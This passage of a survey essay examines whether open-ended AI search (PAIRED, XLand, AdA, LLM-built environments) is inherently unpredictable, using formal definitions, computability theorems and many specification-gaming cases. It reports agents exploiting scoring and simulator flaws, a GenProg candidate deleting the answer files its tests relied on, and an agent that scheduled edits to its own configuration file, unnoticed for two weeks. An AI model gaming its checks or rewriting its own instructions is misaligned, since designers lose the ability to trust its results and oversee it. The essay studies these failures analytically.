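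In practice, the program estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score over several tries. This produces a gap even between equally good agents if their scores vary, so the designer can earn some reward from levels that reveal no difference in skill.

The team tested the agents on levels designed by people, with 50 trials for each method. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a designer that was itself trained to make them fail solved them in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposed several changes to PAIRED, including a bonus for keeping the networks' choices varied. With these changes, PAIRED matched newer methods that save and replay useful levels.

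Dennis and colleagues point out that the levels PAIRED built often looked like parts of a maze from the agent's point of view, although "the idea of a maze was never explicitly specified". This is weak evidence of unpredictability, because PAIRED's designer could place only the agent, the goal and blocks, and was rewarded for levels that one agent could get through and another could not. A person given the same job would probably have started building corridors quite soon, though it would be harder to predict where those corridors would run.

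### XLand and its 3.4 million tasks

DeepMind's XLand generates games and the 3D worlds they are played in, which have several floors, movable objects and up to three players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how XLand builds goals from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, which it joins with "and" and "or". A task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the other players' strategies. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks.

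A filter selected these tasks. It accepted a task only if the agent rarely did very well on it but reliably did better than a player that acted at random, and the random player did badly. The program adjusted the thresholds during training by copying the settings of the more successful agents, with small changes. Without the filter, performance fell by about 65%.

Over five generations the training tasks changed in ways that Stooke and colleagues call "purely emergent". Opponents got stronger, games became more competitive and goals offered fewer alternatives. The term is fair in that no one had programmed a preference for competitive games. Harder tasks were to be expected, because the filter removes tasks once they become easy, but it wasn't clear from the rules where the difficulty would come from.

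The agents' most striking behavior occurred in a hand-written test. An agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It could not have met this situation in training, because the world generator always made such floors accessible. The agent walked around looking for a way up, then started throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

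Stooke and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the throwing, which might have been a search for a hidden ramp or just a habit of stirring things up when nothing else works. DeepMind writes that such behaviors "often appear to be accidental" but that they occur consistently, and it shows the agents reaching the pyramid in several ways. The researchers had supplied a slab and a freezing gadget in a world without a ramp, and they labeled the test "tool use". They had presumably thought of the solution before the agent found it, so the ramp should not count as a failed expectation.

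In another test, the researchers hypothesized that agents might learn to avoid conflict when they had an equally good alternative. They built a game specifically to test this, in which an agent could use either of two spheres and its opponent wanted one of them. They played 13 snapshots of the agent, taken at different points in training, against each other in all 169 pairings, with 1,000 worlds for each pairing. Agents with more training left the disputed sphere alone more often, even though this didn't earn them more reward on average. The researchers had foreseen this behavior although nobody had specified it, but the paper doesn't say when they wrote the hypothesis down.

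In one game, the agent had to stop a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope. It scored whenever the ball was neither on the bottom floor nor in its hands. The fourth-generation agent kept picking the ball up and dropping it, collecting points while it fell. This satisfied the rule but isn't really what "stop rolling" suggests. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope and tried to block it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the game. In this case, further training produced behavior closer to what the designers seem to have intended.

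### AdA and the one-month limit

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents AdA, XLand's successor. Its worlds have extra rules that make certain objects vanish when they meet and others appear in their place. Some of these rules are hidden from the agent, which has several attempts at each task to work them out by experiment. It has to rely on its memory, because its network no longer changes at that stage. The single-agent version trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Its curriculum kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, much as PAIRED rewards its designer for high-regret tasks.

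AdA improved with practice on more than 80% of unfamiliar test tasks, and on 30 hand-written ones it improved about as quickly as human players. When two copies played together, they explored separately at first and then divided the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall. According to the paper, this "was not explicitly incentivised during training", apart from the players' shared reward. But dividing the work is often the quickest way to earn a shared reward, so this was again a behavior that nobody had specified but that an observer might reasonably have expected.

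AdA's failures were perhaps harder to foresee. People could do a task called Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA could not. According to the paper, such situations are extremely rare in its training worlds. Anyone who had seen the earlier XLand agent use a slab as a ramp might well have expected AdA to succeed.

AdA's scores came closest to contradicting an expectation. Five attempts at a task last at most 1,500 steps, so a memory that covers 1,800 should be enough. But performance kept improving as the memory grew to 4,200 steps, which the paper calls "interesting". The paper suggests that the network can more easily use memories it can look up directly than traces of older events carried in newer memories. The scores were otherwise very regular, rising fairly smoothly with network size and varying so little between seeds that the team used a single seed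 for many comparisons.

XLand's second version allows more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but Hughes and colleagues write that, for a human observer, AdA's novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network, and conclude that with ten times as much computation AdA would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. This is their interpretation of AdA's results, not a direct measurement of observers' surprise. It fits what happened with the original POET. In both cases, the number of possible environments was a poor guide to how long new things would keep appearing, since billions of arrangements of the same few ingredients can require the same skills.

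### Worlds made by AI models

Since then, researchers have begun to use general-purpose AI models to make the environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most research still treats environments as fixed, and recommends adjusting their tasks and rules to the agent's current abilities.

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) does this with a coding agent that builds 3D scenes. A second agent trains in a batch of them, and the coding agent uses the results to design the next batch. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained in fixed environments. In *GenEnv* (2025), one language model invents tasks for another and matches their difficulty to the second model's ability. *GenEnv* reports an "emergent curriculum" in which difficulty and ability rise together "in a stable manner". As with XLand, the designers intended difficulty to rise,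 so the "emergent" result was the one they planned.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a DeepMind agent that practices in worlds generated by the model Genie 3. One task was to find a lollipop in a candy store. Another AI model scored the attempts, and the agent trained on its own experience. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. Although it practiced in city scenes, the agent also improved on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained.

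These gains show that the agents got better results, but very little about how they got them. An agent's score can rise because it has learned to search a shop sensibly or because it has found a quirk in the generated world or the scoring model. Such quirks could also be harder to anticipate than box surfing was, because the hide-and-seek team could have read the rule that moved its agents, while a world like Genie 3's has no written movement rule to check.

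In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 write both environments and agents as readable Python programs, for mazes, navigation around obstacles and simulated city driving. In each round, the model proposes several new environments, and the system keeps the one in which the current agents succeed least often. The model then writes a new agent for that environment. To avoid losing old skills, the system picks at random from all the agents so far, with probabilities chosen to maximize the lowest success rate across the environments.

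Rewarding the designer when agents fail favors impossible mazes, which is the problem PAIRED was meant to solve. For the mazes, Sygkounas and colleagues use hand-written checks that a level can be completed, so solvability depends on how good those checks are. They suggest regret as a possible improvement. The agents' strategies are easier to examine than a neural network's, because a researcher who sees a strange success can open the program and find the lines responsible.

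## The view that unpredictability is built into open-ended search

Most of the unplanned behavior in POET, XLand and their successors would not have astonished a well-informed observer. Some researchers argue that this should not reassure us, because a search meant to keep producing new things must eventually produce things its observers cannot foresee, even with better simulators and better scores.

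### The claim and its supporters

Sheth and colleagues make the claim most directly, in the version of their position paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They write that unpredictability is "not incidental but structurally part of" open-ended AI. They contrast it with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is fixed and forecasters can expect that a trained agent will probably do things that earn a lot of it. Open-ended systems have no such stable goal, and some favor behavior unlike anything seen before.

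This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the hide-and-seek agents had the same reward throughout and still surprised their makers with box surfing. Each POET walker also had an ordinary score for its own course. A fixed reward lets people predict what agents will try to achieve, but often not how they will do it.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a designer influences the outcome of open-ended search indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy, and that small changes to the setup can have large effects later. The agents may also acquire their own drives. Hunger, for example, evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. To predict the deaths from obesity, someone who knew only that evolution favors survival and reproduction would have had to foresee both hunger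 and its effects where food is cheap.

Lehman and colleagues make the broadest suggestion, that surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". They reason that biological evolution constantly surprises biologists and that digital evolution is the same process in another medium, so people should expect surprises from it by default. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with their own definition of surprise as part of an observer's experience. If surprise depends on the observer, it can be universal only for a certain class of observers, presumably people with roughly our knowledge and ability to calculate.

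### Open-endedness in symbols

Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", and their definition makes this precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be designs, game strategies or scientific papers. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts tries to predict a later one, number T. The loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how badly the prediction turns out, and E stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

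- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be later artifacts that they would predict even worse, though the very next artifact doesn't have to be harder to predict than the last. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given later artifact better.

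Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still. But reading the earlier papers would help the student predict each later one.

They also use two noisy televisions to show why both conditions are necessary. The first shows random static, with every possible picture equally likely. Once the observer has learned this, they still cannot predict the next picture, but their average loss stops rising as more pictures appear, so the static is not novel. On the second television, somebody keeps switching to a channel with a new, arbitrary pattern of static. Each switch can bring something new, but past channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so this television is novel but not learnable.

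Neither television is open-ended, although both are hard to predict in the everyday sense. The definition therefore requires some predictability as well as surprise, because observers must be able to keep learning the system's structure.

Novelty also says less about real observers than it first appears to, because it concerns one who has stopped learning. Suppose an observer's rate of error is 1% × (1 + 1/t − 1/T). This made-up formula satisfies both conditions forever, and gives these errors:

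| Artifact to predict | Observer who stopped learning after artifact 1 | Observer who has seen every earlier artifact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| 10 | 1.90% | 1.01% |
| 100 | 1.99% | 1.00% |

The first observer keeps getting worse but never reaches an error of 2%, while the second keeps getting better. Both are right about 98 times in 100 or more. A system can therefore meet the definition and still be easy to predict, even for someone who stopped paying attention long ago. (It can also be much harder to predict than this. The definition sets no ceiling.)

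The conditions also concern whole artifacts, and a property of an artifact may be much easier to predict than the artifact itself. For example, a machine could flip a coin with an unknown bias, producing one flip as its first artifact, two as its second, and so on. If the loss depends on the probability the observer gave to the exact sequence, as in many machine-learning systems, longer sequences are harder to predict. Each flip also helps the observer estimate the bias, at least on average. The machine is therefore novel and learnable, though hardly creative. If the coin is nearly fair and the observer stops learning after 100 artifacts, they can predict the share of heads to within about 10 percentage points in the next artifact and about 2 in artifact 10,000, even though the exact sequences keep getting harder to predict.

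### From novelty to unforeseeable harm

Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and conclude from it that unpredictability limits people's ability to anticipate harm. They assume that a higher loss means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. Novelty then implies that, whatever observers have seen so far, the system will later produce artifacts they would consider even less likely. Their example is a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries. Some will be harmless, but others might help somebody make a dangerous biological agent, and it is hard to tell at the start which the system will make.

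The conclusion does not follow from the definition of novelty alone. Sheth and colleagues measure harm with a separate function, h, which gives each artifact a value of zero or more, and the definition does not connect h to the observer's loss.

A system's output can be unpredictable without being risky. Suppose an automatic theorem prover keeps producing new theorems, each with a full proof, and a simple, reliable checker examines every step before anyone sees the result. Later theorems build on earlier ones, so a mathematician who has followed the series can predict more than one who hasn't. We can know in advance that the 1,000th theorem will follow from the axioms, even though nobody can say what it will be, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. If the only possible harm is publishing an invalid proof, the risk stays at zero however strange the theorems become.

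A defender of the argument has two good replies. First, mathematics is unusual in having a mechanical test for whether a proof is valid, and there is no comparable test for whether a biological discovery is dangerous. Second, a valid proof can still do harm. It might contain a fast method for factoring large numbers, which would break widely used encryption, and the checker would accept it. The example therefore doesn't show that open-ended systems are safe, but it does show that the argument needs the further premise that the harm depends on details observers can neither foresee nor check before the artifact is used. That premise is plausible for new biological agents and false for invalid proofs, so it has to be argued case by case.

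Sheth and colleagues' formula for a failed safety check has a related problem. They write R_t for the harm that an observer at time t expects from an artifact. The check fails if R_t is below an acceptable threshold for one artifact and above it for a later one. But the same observer makes both estimates at the same time, so the formula, read literally, describes someone who already expects the later artifact to be dangerous. To describe unforeseen harm, it would have to compare a low estimate with high actual harm. They treat misalignment in much the same way, and there they acknowledge that the failure "is not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

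One way to repair the argument is to choose a different loss. Hughes and colleagues let observers decide which features of an artifact to predict, and that choice can change whether an observer finds the artifacts novel. They imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and tries to predict only how often each version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, would beat it. The oracle never finds any version novel, though human experts do. An observer could likewise try to predict only how harmful each artifact will be. If those predictions kept getting worse, harm would be increasingly unpredictable. Researchers would have to measure whether they do, rather than infer it from the system being called open-ended.

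Both conditions cover every future artifact, so no finite record can show that a real system satisfies them. The system might stop producing novel artifacts after the record ends. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon, as they think AdA did for about a month. Researchers can test this version, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after the horizon.

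### What no general method can decide

A second group of arguments comes from the theory of computation, which has shown that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. These arguments don't depend on any particular definition of open-endedness.

The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing's 1936 work showed that it is unsolvable. Suppose we had a perfect tester that could always predict which would happen. We could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of another program and uses the tester to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the prediction is that the other program would finish, and stops otherwise. If we give the contrary program its own text, it does the opposite of what the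 tester predicts, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything a program might do. If a property concerns a program's behavior rather than its text, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose we had a perfect detector for programs that ever send a certain dangerous command. We could take any program that never sends the command, add an instruction to send it when the program finishes, and run the detector on the result. This would show whether the original program finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

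This is relevant to open-ended search because a search that can produce any program can produce ones that defeat a given detector. But the theorem leaves several ways to get useful guarantees:

- **A time limit.** A game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps, so anyone can find out what two trained agents will do in a particular game by running it to the end.
- **A cautious checker.** A checker may approve only programs it can prove safe and reject all the others. It will turn away many safe programs, but it doesn't have to approve a dangerous one.
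- **A restricted system.** An engineer can pass a walker's motor commands through a few lines of code that cap the force. It is then possible to prove that no command will exceed the cap, whatever the neural network has learned.

The last of these requires no understanding of the network, but it ensures only that the limit holds. A walker with capped motors can still fall over or crush something.

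### Properties that only simulation reveals

A related argument rests on weak emergence, Bedau's term for properties that people can work out only by simulating the system. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, calls such behavior computationally irreducible and argues that this makes emergence objective and independent of any observer. If so, this would support the view that some unpredictability belongs to the system itself.

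Others doubt that weak emergence is entirely objective. Bedau claims that even a calculator with unlimited power would have to simulate a system to predict its behavior. In the formal account in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), whether this is true depends on which theories the calculator may use. Jessica Wilson and others have objected that weak emergence describes the limits of our knowledge and not a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer that objection.

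The dispute has limited bearing on practical prediction, because developers can usually simulate software by running it. To find out what a search will produce in its first million steps, they can run a copy with the same seed on an isolated computer. This can take a lot of computation, and it fails where people most need it, with systems that interact with the outside world, because nobody can copy those systems' inputs in advance. For example, a simulation run today can't include the events that an agent will read about in tomorrow's news and react to.

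According to *A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems* (2016), Bedau himself noted that even when nobody can compress a simulation, its results may show regularities that compact laws can describe. A researcher who has watched a hundred runs may know what to expect from the next without being able to derive it from the rules.

### Proofs about open-ended evolution

Two theorems apply these ideas to evolving systems. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues model evolution as a computation that turns each state of a population into the next. They call a state adapted if a short program can compute a description of the environment from it, and ask when adapted states occur.

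They first consider a weak form of open-endedness, in which complexity keeps reaching new heights. This is too easy to satisfy, because by some measures of complexity even a program that lists every string of symbols in order would qualify. They therefore define a strong form, in which complexity must also not fall significantly. They measure complexity with three quantities that are low for both simple patterns and random noise. They prove that if a system's adapted states are open-ended in this strong sense, no program can list the times at which they occur, and any given method can identify only a limited number of them.

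The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could list the times at which adapted states occur. We could then specify the millionth adapted state by giving the system's rules and starting point, the listing program and the number 1,000,000. Only the number changes from one adapted state to the next. Infinitely often, that number has no pattern, so the state's complexity is close to that of the fixed program. Complexity would therefore keep falling back to about that level, which the strong definition forbids.

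This limit is real but narrow. It assumes infinitely many possible states and applies to three measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues only conjecture that it holds for others. Their one example of a strongly open-ended system, adapted from work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, could not run on an ordinary computer because it would need a solution to the halting problem. They have not shown that POET or any other working system is open-ended in this sense. The theorem also doesn't rule out calculating what state a system will be in at step 5,000.

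Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution*, asks a question closer to what safety researchers want to know. Could biologists with a perfect model of how a population changes from one generation to the next determine whether the 1918 influenza strain will ever cause another pandemic? If it will, they can run the model until the pandemic occurs, but if it won't, the run never ends and they may never be sure.

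Since genomes are strings of letters, we can assign a whole number to every possible state of the population. Day calls evolution progressive if some computable way of numbering the states makes the number rise in every generation. He proves that evolution is progressive if and only if an algorithm can decide, for any given state, whether it will ever occur.

If the state's number rises every generation, we can decide whether a given state will ever occur. For a state numbered 500, we run the model until the number passes 500, and if the state hasn't appeared by then, it never will. Conversely, if we can already decide which states occur, we can give even numbers to those states in order of appearance and odd numbers to all the others. The number then rises every generation.

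This seems to me the theoretical result most relevant to safety, because people would like to prove that a dangerous outcome will never happen.

 

Day notes, however, that some particular questions may have answers even when the general question does not. Biologists confidently expect microbes to evolve resistance to a new drug, partly because they have seen it happen so often, and the theorem applies only to predictions deduced from a model. The theorem also doesn't rule out answering questions about a fixed number of generations, since anyone with the model can run it for, say, 1,000 generations and check the result.

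The theorem would not apply in the same form if evolution had only finitely many possible states, because the model would eventually stop changing or repeat itself. But this helps little in practice, because the smallest of influenza's eight genome segments alone has about 4⁸⁰⁰ possible versions, roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ times the number of atoms in the universe.

Broader questions are not always easier to answer, although the coin machine's share of heads was easier to predict than its exact sequences. Suppose we add a clock to the model, so that each state includes its generation number. Evolution is now progressive, and we can decide whether a given strain will dominate in generation 5,000 by running the model that far. But whether the strain will ever dominate may be as hard to decide as before. Day makes a similar point about symptoms and drug resistance, which many different genomes can produce.

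### Regularities at a higher level

Ecoffet and colleagues explain clearly why open-ended search is hard to predict, but they also suggest that predicting it might not be hopeless. They write that there may be "important higher-level regularities" that act as attractors, which are outcomes a system tends toward from many different starting points. They present this as a question for research.

The evidence they mention from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which shows that people can reliably reshape at least some products of an open-ended process. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage and failed to control it. The fox breeders chose the parents of every generation and could adjust their choices as they went, while nobody had that control over the toads. This suggests that prediction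 is easier when someone keeps selecting for the outcome they want, though two examples can't establish it.

Sheth and colleagues give a reason to distrust such regularities. In response to claims that groups of agents naturally learn to cooperate, they argue that coordination in controlled settings may not carry over to systems that run for a long time with few constraints. A system may also change what made it regular. They cite a report that OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf, scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behavior only two weeks later. Tests run before the change would have been a poor guide to how the agent behaved afterward.

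However, their own proposals for making such systems safer depend on some things remaining predictable. They suggest keeping exploration close to behavior already known to be safe, limiting how much more complex each artifact may be than the last, and confining systems to isolated environments. These measures also have drawbacks. Sheth and colleagues argue that speed, novelty and safety always trade off, so that improving any two makes the third worse. The theorem prover suggests that the size of the loss varies a great deal. Its checker takes some time but excludes no valid theorem, whereas a search for new biological molecules that stayed close to known safe ones would miss many of the discoveries people wanted it to make.

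## The view that surprises mostly expose faulty simulators and scores

A mundane explanation for a surprising result is that the search found a mistake in the simulator or the score. If so, the result shows more about the setup than about the search, and the surprises should stop once the mistake is fixed. Sheth and colleagues instead think open-ended search is inherently unpredictable.

### The argument

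If an error in the setup makes an odd behavior score better than the intended one, an evolutionary search will favor the odd behavior, because nothing in the program represents what the designer wanted. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux write in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) that optimization algorithms "have no reason to avoid exploiting" whatever a simulator models badly. Most engineers, by contrast, know roughly where their simulations are inaccurate and don't rely on those parts.

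On this account, surprise comes from the designer's ignorance of the setup. The outcome was foreseeable, because anyone who knew about the error could have expected the search to use it. Surprises should therefore be common in new simulators and rare in ones that people have used and repaired for years. Lehman and colleagues similarly report that seasoned researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, though even they sometimes get comical results when they first explore a new simulation.

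Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe behavior that meets the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended. They blame it on a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", but they expect the problem to get harder as agents improve and don't expect repairs to eliminate it. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, told Times Higher Education that they had done what he asked "but not the way that I wanted".

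### How a search comes to use an error

Sims built his creatures out of jointed blocks and bred them for traits such as swimming speed. His simulator moved them in small time steps, at first using the Euler method, which treats each part's velocity as constant during a step. That is nearly true of slow movements, but when a part swings back and forth quickly, the method moves it slightly too far in every step and leaves it with slightly more energy than it should have.

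A weight on a spring shows how fast this error grows. If the weight swings f times per second and each step lasts Δt seconds, one step multiplies its energy by

1 + (2πf × Δt)²

With time steps of a thousandth of a second, a simulated weight that swings once per second gains about 4% in energy each second. At ten swings per second, its energy grows about fifty-fold each second. These figures would differ for a creature in water, which also loses energy to drag, but rapid twitching would still gain much more energy from the error than slow paddling. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

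A mutation that made a creature twitch a little also made it a little faster, so it had more offspring, and some of those twitched more. Evolution could therefore exploit the error without the creatures detecting it. It exposed other errors in the same way. Some creatures moved by hitting themselves with a paddle, which violated the conservation of momentum. Some jumpers touched two corners of their bodies together, and the faulty collision code threw them into the air. After Sims fixed such errors, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

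Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing them back up, which added energy that a real floor would not, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

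The shortcut was reasonable for a robot of fixed design. It failed because the search could change the robot's body, and the simulation's accuracy depended on the body.

In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software decides how hard to press on the drums. The score favored low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Computers often store numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero, like a car's odometer. The evolved controllers created a force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it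 as zero, and they got a perfect score because zero force causes no stress.

Some errors lower an agent's score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes one in software that imitates an Atari game console. When an agent reached a million points, the program gave it a reward of minus one million. In the game Asterix, an agent that played almost perfectly therefore seemed to drop to a random score below a million, and a weaker agent could look better. The same error affected Video Pinball and Defender. A search tends to expose errors that raise scores, but researchers may never find those that lower them, because the agent may just seem to perform poorly.

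### Three questions for sorting a surprise

We can test the argument on particular cases by asking up to three questions:

1. Would the behavior survive a perfect simulator? If not, it depended on a simulator bug.
2. Would it survive a correct score, meaning one that rewarded exactly what the designer wanted? If not, the score was at fault.
3. If it would survive both, is it a legitimate solution that nobody had thought of?

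Sims's falling towers are an easy case for this view. Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike motion. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get farther. If a ten-meter pole tips over on its foot, its center moves five meters sideways, which averages half a meter per second over the ten seconds. The fault was in the score, which counted falling as travel. A perfect simulator would not have helped, because a real tower also falls over. Sims corrected the score by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

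GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which the tests did not count as out of order. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg stayed under the limit by producing programs that slept forever. In a third project, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the flawed test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

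GenProg works on real software, so no simulator was at fault, and a correct score would rule out all of these tricks. The team could have prevented the deletion with a better formula or by making the files read-only. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent cannot affect its own task specification. That assumption was false here, because GenProg could delete the files. A correct score therefore requires both the right formula and protection for the files and code that compute it.

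The Atari game Q\*bert is harder to classify. *Back to Basics* (2018), a study of simple evolutionary methods, reports that a neural network found two ways to score without finishing the game. In one, the network completed the first level, but the game did not move on to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000.

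Whether this would survive a perfect simulator depends on what the simulator imitates. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version, doubted that the same thing would happen there. But the network was playing the Atari 2600 home console version. In *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a forum member replying to LS650 (2018) wondered whether a person could do it on the original hardware. A perfect simulator of the console would remove the error if the imperfect simulator had introduced it, but not if it was already in the original home game.

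In the other trick, the network lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, collected the points, and repeated this indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues call this a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list that Krakovna maintains, says instead that the points earn an extra life each time. In that case the game may have been working as its programmers intended, and the only flaw would be in the score.

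The elbow-walking robot is probably legitimate. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large collection of gaits for it in simulation. The search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues mention no physics error, and a robot with badly damaged feet might need such a gait. However, the gait did benefit from a scoring rule that ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to flip over.

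Adrian Thompson used no simulator when he evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. He evolved the connections on a real, reconfigurable chip. After 5,000 generations the circuit did the task perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been influencing the rest electromagnetically. The solution was legitimate, though very strange, if the goal was to find out what evolution could do with that chip, but a score for a design to manufacture should have included other chips and temperatures. Lehman and colleagues present the circuit as exceeding expectations, while Krakovna's list includes it as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that gaming and desirable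 novelty lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them.

Some surprises pass both tests more clearly. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a standard logic puzzle, and it produced a solution with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. The experimenters suspected a bug in the score, so they ran the solution on every possible case. It got all of them right, which showed that the score was not at fault. The solution could use fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

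Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots that drove toward a light. A well-known design steers with small left and right turns, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light. They found that a very large share of possible settings produced spinning, while the classic design needed a delicate balance of settings. Spinning robots also performed better at high speeds and got stuck in corners less often. The surprise reflected a failure to understand the setup, but nothing in the setup needed repair.

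The questions work least well for the most open-ended systems. Tierra, a system of self-copying programs, has no score to correct and models no outside physics that it could get wrong. Thomas Ray expected to tinker with it, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Its parasites used a feature that let programs find code by matching a pattern, even if the code belonged to a neighbor.

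In Avida, another world of self-copying programs, some organisms doubled the length of their genomes. Their copying loop checked for the end of the genome only after every two instructions, so it could miss the end of a genome with an odd number of instructions and copy the genome again. This looks like a bug to a programmer, but a biologist might compare it to genome duplication in nature. We can't decide between these views by checking a more accurate version of Avida, because Avida isn't a model of some other place where these programs live.

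### How many of the cases are bugs

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes in four categories. Each category has eight if stories from different teams are counted separately and Thompson's circuit is counted as part of the Hodjat story in which it appears. The first three categories correspond roughly to the three questions. The fourth contains cases that resemble biology, such as Tierra's parasites.

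By the three questions, a few stories seem to belong in different categories. The collection lists a faulty model of carbon atoms under scores, although the physics was wrong. It lists two robot arms under bugs, although neither gained anything from faulty physics as far as the descriptions show. Researchers disabled one arm's gripper so that it could not open, but the arm struck a box in a way that forced the gripper open and made it hold the box. A bug had switched off the other arm's main motor, which made the task harder, and the arm learned to turn itself by inertia by whipping its elbow around.

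| Category | Stories as filed | After moving three |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified scores | 8 | 7 |
| Bugs | 8 | 7 |
| Solutions beyond expectations | 8 | 10 |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 8 |

Bugs account for about a quarter of the stories in either column, and bugs and faulty scores together account for about half. But the editors chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the even split is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in practice. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners".

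Krakovna's list also supports this view. The copy, whose newest source dates from 2021, has 62 entries, and about 20 of them involve a bug in a game, simulator or other program. In one, an algorithm that was about to lose a hockey game made an opposing player disappear and forced a draw. In most of the others, the task or score allowed unintended behavior. For example, a Roomba rewarded for speed and penalized for hitting its bumper sensors learned to drive backward because it had no bumpers at the back. In six entries, an agent fooled the person or trained model judging it.

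The total depends on what counts as a bug. The hide-and-seek entry includes both box surfing, which mostly followed from the movement rule, and ramps that went through walls. Another entry describes an agent that practiced inside a neural network's imitation of a video game and learned to move so that monsters' fireballs never formed. The imitation was inaccurate, but no programmer had written faulty code.

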